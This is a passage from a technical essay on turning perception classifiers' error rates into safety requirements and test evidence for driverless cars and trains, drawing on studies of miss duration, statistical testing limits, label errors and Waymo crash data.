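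Like Goldman and Tsotsos, Lohn (2020) argues along these lines in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. He calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the loosest numerical limit he lists for aviation, 10⁻³ failures per hour.

Lohn also lists limits per use. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 had error rates above 1%. He notes that such rates correspond to the lowest integrity level if each image counts as one use, but are too high for any level if the classifier runs continuously.

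Under the direct conversion, doubling the camera's rate to 20 images a second would also double the errors to 72 an hour. The camera would appear twice as dangerous, even though it would give the vehicle more chances to detect each obstacle. The conversion would be right for a system in which an error on any single image causes an accident. In most vehicles, a missed obstacle is dangerous only if it is in the way and the miss lasts long enough to affect how the vehicle drives.

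Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection systems on recorded drives and calculated how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical event.

Kaul and colleagues report that the three systems missed cars 10,671 times in the nuScenes recordings. About 22% of these misses would have required braking at 4 metres per second squared or more, but roughly 90% of that group were more than 1.75 metres to the side of the recording car's path. That leaves about 2% of all misses that would have required such braking and were closer to the path. The 2% is only a rough guide, because the method is intended for finding errors worth a closer look, not for certifying a vehicle.

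### Counting encounters

A better conversion starts from the occasions on which the vehicle needs the detector:

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand × probability that harm follows

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) uses the same three factors in a template for arguing that a perception system is safe. BMW's calculation for a partly blocked lane also uses them, but splits the last factor into the chance of a collision and the chance of death. For a detector that can abstain, a miss here means reporting a clear path without abstaining.

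The last factor depends on the situation and on how long the miss lasts. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulations of motorway driving in which the car's perception lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, leading to a collision in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. Collisions were less common in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% when perception worked normally.

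This factor is needed if the limit is on accidents, but should be set to 1 if the limit already applies to missed obstacles. BMW's example limit of 5×10⁻⁷ per encounter already allows for the chances of collision and death, so including them again would make the detector look safer than it is.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply a limit to the misses themselves. They studied driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h and set a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. Their example assumes two demands a day, each of which is an obstacle or a period of degraded sensor data. Treating both as obstacles, a detector that misses 0.1% of them has a failure rate of

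2/24 × 0.001 = 8.3×10⁻⁵ per hour,

which is about 830 times the limit. The table compares this with the direct conversion and with two limits that apply per encounter.

| Meaning of 0.1% | Resulting rate | Limit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong images, at 10 images a second | 36 per hour | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3.6 billion times too high |
| Missed obstacles, freight train with 2 a day | 8.3×10⁻⁵ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 830 times too high |
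| Missed encounters, BMW's blocked-lane example | 10⁻³ per encounter | 5×10⁻⁷ per encounter | 2,000 times too high |
| Missed obstacles, safe.trAIn regional train | 10⁻³ per encounter | 10⁻² per encounter | 10 times better than required |

The first row compares errors of any kind with a limit on dangerous failures, so its factor of 3.6 billion has little meaning. The other rows each compare the same kind of failure, but their results still differ by a factor of 20,000 because the limits are based on different assumptions about risk.

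If the freight train meets two obstacles a day, the limit allows its detector to miss at most about one in 830,000. If the train met only one obstacle in a year of continuous running, a miss rate of 0.1% would give 1.1×10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is close to the limit.

The classifier may also have to share the limit with other parts of the system. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes reserving part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures for the AI's errors and leaving the rest for random hardware faults. If the classifier received half of the freight train's limit, the factor of 830 would double to about 1,700.

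### How an average can hide missed obstacles

The last three rows of the table take 0.1% as the share of obstacles that the detector misses. A classifier's overall error rate doesn't provide this figure. If π is the share of images that contain an obstacle, m the share of those in which the classifier misses it, and f the share of clear images in which it reports an obstacle, then

overall error rate = π · m + (1 − π) · f.

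Suppose one image in 10,000 contains an obstacle. A model that always reports a clear track misses every obstacle (m = 1) and never raises a false alarm (f = 0). Its error rate is still only 0.01%, ten times lower than 0.1%.

In this example, an overall error rate of 0.1% does not limit how many obstacles the model misses, because missing every obstacle would account for only a tenth of its errors. At 10 images a second, an average of only 3.6 images an hour contain an obstacle, so at least 32 of the 36 hourly errors in the direct conversion must be false alarms, which a limit on missed obstacles does not cover.

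A confidence threshold may not solve the problem. If this model gave every answer the same well-calibrated score of 0.9999, the system could only accept all its answers or reject them all.

Braband and Schäbe argue that engineers have to weight classification errors by importance, not just count them. Salay and colleagues do this by measuring the miss rate only where it matters for a particular hazard. To assess the risk of hitting a stopped car, they selected lidar images from the KITTI driving dataset that had a car directly ahead, and ignored errors on all other objects. The detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones.

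### From 12 images to one sign

A miss rate per image still has to be converted into a miss rate per encounter, because a vehicle usually takes many images of the same obstacle. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, by Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to do this for a camera system that warns pilots when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign.

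The system has to decide within 12 images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second) and must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while braking, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for detection. The system confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.

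The limit comes from the aircraft's safety analysis. Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the system is only a backup, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. The analysis allots the sign detector 4×10⁻⁴ failures per flight. Pai uses half of this, 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, because an aircraft meets two such signs per flight on average.

If p is the chance of missing the sign in one image and the misses are independent, the chance of failing to confirm it is

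P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 10%, the result is 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The limit would allow p to be as high as 12.4%, and Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. Under this assumption, a detector with an error rate that seems poor by the standards of machine learning is good enough for its safety task.

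The confirmation rule also affects the permitted miss rate. The detector could miss about 17% of images if the rule required 5 detections, but only about 8% if it required 7. A looser rule makes false warnings more likely, a problem Pai leaves for later work.

Abstentions count against this allowance if the system treats them as images without a detection. Abstaining on 23% of the images of a sign would then exceed the 12.4%, even if every accepted answer were correct. A confidence threshold would help only if the system handled abstentions differently from misses, for example by warning the pilots that its view was unclear.

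### When misses are not independent

The calculation for the sign is valid only if the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next. At the other extreme, if the detector either recognised a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, a 10% miss rate would make it fail on 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, because each one shows nearly the same scene as the one before. He defends the calculation as a way to set requirements, on the grounds that random behaviour lies between the best and the worst case. He also says that engineers must verify the finished system on realistic image sequences. This verification is essential because a detector can meet the requirement of 10% per image and still fail far too often per sign.

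Suppose one sign in 5,000 is so faded that the detector misses it in every image, while misses on all other signs are independent, with a 10% chance per image. The faded signs alone would use up the entire limit of 2×10⁻⁴, but they would raise the average miss rate per image only from 10% to 10.02%, which an ordinary image test would be unlikely to reveal.

Between the two extremes, the result depends on how long misses last. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulates misses with a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object in the next image depends only on whether the detector missed it in the current one. The model has two settings, the overall share of time spent missing the object and the average length of a miss. Applying it to the sign detector, with the overall miss rate held at 10%, gives the following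 results:

| Average length of a miss | Chance of failing to confirm the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 images (independent misses) | 0.005% | A quarter of the limit |
| 2 images | 1.1% | About 54 times too high |
| 5 images | 5.7% | About 290 times too high |
| All 12 images fail together | 10% | 500 times too high |

Most of the benefit of taking several images disappears once misses last two images on average, or a fifth of a second at 10 images a second. Engineers could redesign the confirmation rule for longer misses, but only if they know how long the misses last.

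### How long misses last in practice

There are good reasons to expect misses to persist. Braband and Schäbe point out that a classifier that gets one example wrong may also get a whole group of similar examples wrong, and successive images of the same object are very similar. Motro and Ghosh write in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) that detections at nearby times are highly correlated. In their example, a lidar detector lost a black car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. Both causes can last much longer than a single image.

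Assuming independence can also cause errors in the tracker, the software that follows objects from one image to the next. In a simplified calculation for this car, Motro and Ghosh start with a 99.9% probability that the car exists. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance, three misses in a row reduce that probability to 11%, and the tracker may stop tracking the car as a result. If it allows for the car being temporarily undetectable, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

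Kaul and colleagues found much longer misses. In one recording, a system combining cameras and lidar failed to match a real vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or about 160 frames in a row at 10 labelled frames a second. The system detected 56% of cars overall, so if misses were independent, the chance of missing a given car 160 times in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. In another recording, the same system missed a vehicle in its lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two frames a second.

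Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases show that long misses occur but not how often. The researchers also count a detection as a miss if its position is off by more than 2 metres, an error that a real vehicle might tolerate. A long miss is not always an emergency. During the 16-second miss, both vehicles slowed down and stopped, and avoiding a collision never required braking harder than 2.4 metres per second squared.

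*TRIM* (2026), a monitor that predicts when an object detector will fail, provides more indirect evidence that failures persist. It predicted failures one time step ahead as well as it recognised current ones, and did only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead. This suggests that the conditions behind failures often last for a second or more. However, the test did not record which object the detector missed, so an apparently long failure could be a series of short misses of different objects in a difficult scene.

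Other misses are brief. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines objects that a detector misses in a single frame but finds in the frames just before and after. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that neural networks often fail to detect an object consistently from frame to frame, even when little has moved, and may find it in only one of two nearly identical images from a stereo camera. Taking more images helps with these brief misses. In Motro and Ghosh's tests, allowing for persistent misses barely improved tracking with their strongest detector, raising the accuracy score from 86.4 to 86.6, possibly because that detector had few unexpected misses.

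Real detectors therefore seem to produce a mixture of brief and long misses, and the long ones account for most of the risk. Selective prediction may be least useful against the long misses. Brief misses often show up as a dip in the detection score, which a threshold could catch, but a tracker can usually bridge such gaps anyway. When a detector confidently misses an unusual object for several seconds, both the threshold and the tracker have little information to use. None of these studies measured how abstention changes the length of the remaining misses.

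### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through the whole conversion for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes 10 frames a second. The tracker loses the stopped vehicle only after the detector misses it in 9 consecutive frames, and in the worst case, interrupting the braking for another 5 frames makes a collision unavoidable. A collision therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames.

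To be cautious, Salay and colleagues replaced the measured miss rates with the upper ends of their 99% confidence intervals, 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones. Assuming misses were independent, they calculated that the chance of 14 or more was at most 1.15×10⁻⁵ in an ordinary scene and 2.06×10⁻³ in a crowded one. Weighting these two bounds by how often each type of scene occurs gives about 10⁻⁴ per approach.

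Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of this figure, although they make up only about 4% of all scenes and the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. The test set contained only 67 crowded scenes, which left a wide margin of uncertainty, so most of the calculated risk in this case reflects a lack of data.

The final result is a collision probability of at most 2.2×10⁻⁷, which looks close to a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But its unit is one frame, or a tenth of a second. The calculation assumes that the car meets a stopped vehicle at every intersection, with 500 metres between intersections. At 40 km/h, that means 80 approaches an hour, so the hourly rate is

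80 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.008 collisions per hour,

or one every 125 hours. This is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions about how often cars are stopped ahead and how often misses lead to a collision. It also relies on an optimistic one, that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues note that this is reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector may miss in every frame. If all misses lasted for the entire approach, the measured miss rate of 5.2% would apply to each approach, giving about four collisions an hour.

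### Stating the requirement per encounter

A limit on the average error rate cannot distinguish between these cases. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, suggests that requirements may also have to limit successive errors, or require errors to be spread evenly across types of input. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) applies a similar idea to faults in object detectors, counting an error as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames, or half a second of video. The right number of frames depends on the vehicle's speed, its braking distance and how its tracker handles gaps.

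Engineers can avoid the assumption of independence by treating each encounter as a single test, which the detector passes if it recognises the obstacle early enough for the vehicle to react. The share of encounters it fails directly estimates the miss probability in the conversion formula. But recordings contain far fewer encounters than images. The ten KITTI scenes that Motro and Ghosh used for testing contain 8,307 labelled views of vehicles, but only 281 different vehicles.

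## How much testing a very low error rate needs

A detector that misses 1% of vehicles would still have about a 6% chance of recognising all 281 of those vehicles. A test without failures therefore only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate, and that limit falls as the number of independent trials grows.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest value that survives satisfies

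(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the system runs continuously, n is the number of hours instead of trials.

Salem and colleagues apply the rule to their own results. In their best case, their method of setting thresholds never exceeded its error budget in 500 trials, which they note is still consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

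Turning the formula round gives the amount of failure-free evidence that each requirement calls for:

| Requirement | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Selective error rate of 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 accepted images |
| 1% of demands (safe.trAIn regional train) | 300 obstacles |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (people on the track at a station) | 300,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour (driverless freight train) | 30 million hours |
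| 5×10⁻⁷ per encounter (BMW's blocked-lane example) | 6 million encounters |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (ASIL D hardware limit) | 300 million hours |

A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to reach 300 million hours. They would need just as long to meet BMW's 6 million blocked lanes, because a car meets one only every 50 hours. But a test team could run a train towards 300 obstacles in weeks, so whether testing is feasible depends largely on the method used to derive the requirement.

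In practice, either the test must be longer or the system must be much better than required. A system that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It must be about 4 times better than the limit for an even chance, and 58 times better for a 95% chance. The test can continue after a failure, but the first failure raises the upper limit to 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. If engineers change the software to fix a failure, the earlier trials were, strictly speaking, of a different system.

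Abstention also increases the number of images needed. At 50% coverage, a team needs 60,000 images to get 30,000 accepted ones. Repeated images of the same object do not count as separate trials, because misses can persist from one image to the next. Treating all 8,307 views of the 281 KITTI vehicles as independent would wrongly lower the limit from 1.1% to 0.04%.

### Guarantees for a chosen threshold

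Some methods of setting a confidence threshold come with a mathematical guarantee. The one that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017 works as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a target selective error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may turn out to be wrong.
2. The classifier processes a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that it did not see in training.
3. The method tries a threshold, counts the accepted images and the errors among them, and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the binomial distribution.
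4. If the limit is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold, which accepts more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one. It repeats this, halving the search range each time.

The selective error rate on new images is then no higher than the target with probability at least 1 − δ. In the ImageNet result with 2% top-5 error at about 60% coverage, δ was 0.1%. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any confidence score, but it assumes that the calibration images and new images are all drawn independently from the same distribution.

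The size of the calibration set also limits how low the target can be. A search through 1,000 images tries about ten thresholds, and the method divides δ among them. If δ is 5%, each threshold has to pass at 99.5% confidence, so the 3 in the rule of three becomes 5.3. If a threshold accepts 500 images and all the answers are right, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 5.3/500, or about 1.1%. Gogulapati's calibration set, also 1,000 images, was therefore too small to guarantee the 0.16% error rate measured at half coverage.

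Conformal risk control gives a different guarantee. Lawal and colleagues describe it as limiting the expected value of a bounded loss, provided that the loss only moves in one direction as the threshold changes. A suitable loss for selective prediction is 1 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, since a stricter threshold cannot increase it. Its average is the remaining error rate. The method is harder to apply to the selective error rate, which can rise when coverage falls.

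With n calibration inputs and a target of α, the method chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Even if the system makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, meeting a target of 10⁻⁴ requires 9,999 inputs, and meeting a target of 10⁻⁸ requires almost 100 million. With fewer inputs, the system can meet the target only by rejecting everything.

Conformal risk control needs only a third as many inputs as the rule of three because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the calibration sets that an engineer might have drawn. A manufacturer draws one set and installs the resulting threshold in every car, and the error rate with that threshold may be above α. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee is therefore closer to what a safety case for a fleet needs. Conformal risk control makes a slightly weaker assumption than theirs, exchangeability,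 which means that the calibration inputs and the new input were equally likely to have come in any order. Winter images after a summer calibration violate both assumptions.

Neither method can make up for a lack of data. If a calibration set of 1,000 images contains no accepted errors, it gives almost no evidence about whether the true error rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. Dividing the data into groups makes this worse because each group has fewer examples. Salem and colleagues leave out any group with fewer than 30 examples, but even 30 correct answers out of 30 show only that the error rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in five such groups together, the limit rises to 14%. Setting a separate threshold for each group prevented the violations on one of their two benchmarks, but it reduced the share of questions that the two better models answered by 22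 to 37 percentage points.

### The classic arguments against relying on tests

Engineers faced the same problem with conventional software long before neural networks drove cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft systems that must fail no more than about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require running a thousand copies of the software for 342 years without a failure. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs would mean trusting a statistical model far beyond the data that support it. Redundant versions of the software do not solve the problem either, because engineers would first have to show that the versions fail independently.

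Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is

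t / (t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Engineers can add prior evidence to the formula as b extra hours of failure-free running, which changes it to (b + t) / (b + t + s). For an even chance of surviving a million hours after a test of 1,000, b has to be 999,000. The claim then rests almost entirely on what the engineers believed before the test.

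Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some deaths are likely over such a distance even with a good system. Showing that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

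The arithmetic in all three papers is sound for a system that engineers treat as a black box and judge only by its failures. It rules out demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour on a test track, but it doesn't rule out showing that a system meets a requirement of 1% per obstacle. Engineers can also examine how the system works internally.

### Evidence from outside the road test

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses the term "approval trap" for building a vehicle first and then trying to prove its safety by driving alone. Werling and colleagues instead combine prior assumptions with separate tests of each sensor. In their example, three sensors each face 1,000 representative encounters with a pedestrian and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. If all miss rates were equally plausible beforehand, the estimated chance of missing the next pedestrian after k misses in n encounters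 is

(k + 1) / (n + 2),

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian, and its estimated chance of failing to brake is 1.1×10⁻⁵. Treating the three sensors as one closed system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The hundredfold saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which a test of each sensor on its own cannot confirm.

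Prior evidence can also come from an earlier version of the system. Suppose a freight train's detector has to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, and its predecessor ran for 20 million hours without a miss. If the engineers count half of that experience, they need 20 million more hours instead of 30 million. But they have no measurement to justify counting half rather than a tenth. Developers of conventional software can support such a judgement by inspecting the code. This is harder with a neural network because, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, data, rather than instructions, determine its behaviour.

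Staged and simulated tests save time by producing rare situations on purpose. A train that met one obstacle a year would need 300 years to meet 300 in service. Staging works well for requirements stated per encounter, as long as the encounters vary. Three hundred runs towards the same dummy in the same light amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials.

Simulation can cover many more variations, including crashes that nobody could safely stage. The driverless taxi company Waymo simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are good evidence of how a car reacts to something it has detected, but weaker evidence of whether it would detect it, because the simulated sensors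 would have to produce the same rare errors as the real ones, a problem that safe.trAIn left open.

Monitoring in service eventually provides data over distances that no test programme can cover. Incident counts alone don't show whether a fleet is getting safer, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore ranks studies that divide crashes by distance driven above incident reports as evidence, but notes that the result still depends on which human drivers, roads and conditions are used for comparison. The public also bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the software keeps changing. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each.

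### Why test images are not a random sample

The rule of three and both threshold guarantees need a random sample of the inputs that the system will receive. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image collections are nearly always quota samples. Their creators choose categories, decide how many pictures to include in each, and fill the quotas using search engines or their own cameras. This process does not give every possible image a known chance of selection. Even collections that balance weather, location or skin type control only the factors that their creators thought of.

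A quota sample can give a precise but wrong estimate of the error rate. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles by day and 2% by night, and night scenes make up 5% of the test set but 30% of actual driving. The detector will miss about 0.2% of obstacles in the test but 0.67% on the road. Testing on ten times as many images with the same mix would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.2%. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a real case in which classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had followed the original procedure to assemble them.

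Goldman and Tsotsos are less convincing when they stress how many images are possible, at least 10⁴⁰⁰ for photographs of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. A random sample of 30,000 images gives practically the same limit on the error rate whether it comes from a million images or 10⁴⁰⁰. The problem is how people select the images.

They allow an exception where some process generates the images without anyone choosing them. All the X-rays that a hospital takes in a year could count as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. Recordings of every journey on one railway line, or within one city, come close to this. But nearly all of these recordings show a clear track, so they provide plenty of evidence about false alarms and hardly any about misses. To get enough obstacles, engineers have to stage them or pick them out of other recordings, and the result is a quota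 sample again.

### When the labels are wrong

A test compares the classifier's answers with labels that people have assigned, and some of those labels are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in well-known test sets and asked human reviewers to check them. They found 54 wrong labels among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, or 0.54%, and estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong.

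Wrong labels in the test set matter little for a classifier that is wrong 7% of the time, but they matter a great deal at the low-error end of a risk-coverage curve. Gogulapati's network made 8 apparent errors in 5,000 accepted answers on CIFAR-10. The test set has dozens of wrong labels, so some or even all of these 8 could be correct answers to mislabelled pictures. The effect is worse at a target error rate of 10⁻⁴. If 0.1% of 30,000 accepted images have wrong labels, a perfect classifier will appear to make 30 errors and fail the test.

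Such false errors are fairly easy to correct, because at low error rates the classifier disagrees with few labels and experts can check each one. The opposite mistake is harder to find. If a dark object at dusk is barely visible, both the labeller and the classifier may overlook it, and the test will count the image as a correct "clear track". Reviewing disagreements will never reveal this mistake, because the classifier and the label agree. Engineers can avoid the problem by placing obstacles themselves and recording where they are, or by checking camera images against lidar. To claim one miss in a million, they would also have to show that the labelling missed fewer than one obstacle in a million.

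### What driverless fleets had shown by late 2026

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

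*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the American insurers' road safety institute, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. The law requires Waymo to report even very minor contacts, which human drivers seldom report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving Waymo and other companies and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

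| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: all reportable crashes | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: non-fatal injury | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68% to 89%) |

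The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Some of it comes from Waymo raising the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Other differences between the two groups also affect the result. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues included had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to injure. The comparison cities have hardly any snow, and Waymo lacks the data on human mileage by time of day needed to adjust for night driving. These factors seem unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in injuries, so the evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same kinds of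 street is strong. However, average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than they do is not enough to make a vehicle safe.

The crash descriptions give some indication of how often perception fails. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one crash in which a moving Waymo hit a vehicle or pedestrian and could plausibly bear some responsibility. In that crash, the Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. These results are for whole vehicles, which have several types of sensor and can ask remote staff for advice, so they do not measure the error rate of any classifier or how much abstention contributes.

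Little comparable evidence exists for other fleets. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but according to Understanding AI, the Chinese government does not publish crash data. In the United States, Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish few or no mileage figures.

The records do not yet show whether Waymo's vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's first 50 million miles, while human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. At the human rate, Waymo's expected number was 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number is about six. One fatal crash would be significantly fewer than that at the 95% level, but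 two would not. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The deaths on record also have little to do with missed obstacles. *Data* (2026), an Arizona news report, mentions one death in the federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was killed by another car. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), from CBS News, reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Dallas is not among the areas in Waymo's comparison.

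Showing that a system meets an absolute limit takes more driving than comparing it with human drivers. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 9 million hours. Driving that far without a death would only show a rate below 3.3×10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, three times the EU's indicative figure. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would take 9 billion miles without a failure. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need another 43 years to reach that distance.

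## What a vehicle or train does when its classifier abstains

A selective error rate excludes every input on which the classifier abstained. The vehicle or train is still moving when the classifier abstains, and whatever it does without a usable answer carries its own risk. Henne and colleagues describe a design in which a monitor isolates the neural network when it detects a fault and switches to a verified backup. The switch reduces risk only if the backup is safer than continuing to use the network.

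### Stopping a train and stopping a car

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state in which it can do little harm, like a railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

Obstacle detection on a train can usually be fail-safe. The train brakes to a stand, and the signalling system keeps other trains out of the section it occupies. There are exceptions, such as a burning train in a tunnel, or a stop so long that passengers climb down onto the track. A train can also slow down instead of stopping. If it brakes at a rate a and the detector gives confident answers up to a distance d, the highest speed from which it can stop in time, ignoring delays, is

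v = √(2 · a · d).

A train that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared is limited to about 45 km/h when its detector gives confident results for only the next 100 metres, compared with 110 km/h for the 600 metres that safe.trAIn aimed for.

A car that stops on a motorway can be hit if a driver behind it doesn't notice. Standards therefore use the term "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes it from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, also stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky option in the current situation.

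The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but a car whose classifier has abstained must still perceive its surroundings well enough to get there. Its perception must therefore be fail-operational for the last few hundred metres.

### 360 abstentions an hour

At 10 images a second, a classifier with 99% coverage abstains 360 times an hour, or once every 10 seconds on average. A train that braked at every abstention would hardly move, because it takes about 35 seconds to stop from 100 km/h and the classifier would abstain about three more times in that time.

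The system therefore has to combine images, for example by starting the fallback only after k abstentions in a row. As with misses, the result depends on how long abstentions last. In the two-state model used earlier for misses, if they last L images on average, the number of fallbacks per hour is

(360 / L) · (1 − 1/L)ᵏ⁻¹.

| Average length of an abstention | 3 in a row (0.3 seconds) | 10 in a row (1 second) | 30 in a row (3 seconds) |
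|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 images (independent) | 0.04 per hour | Practically never | Practically never |
| 2 images | 45 per hour | 0.35 per hour | Practically never |
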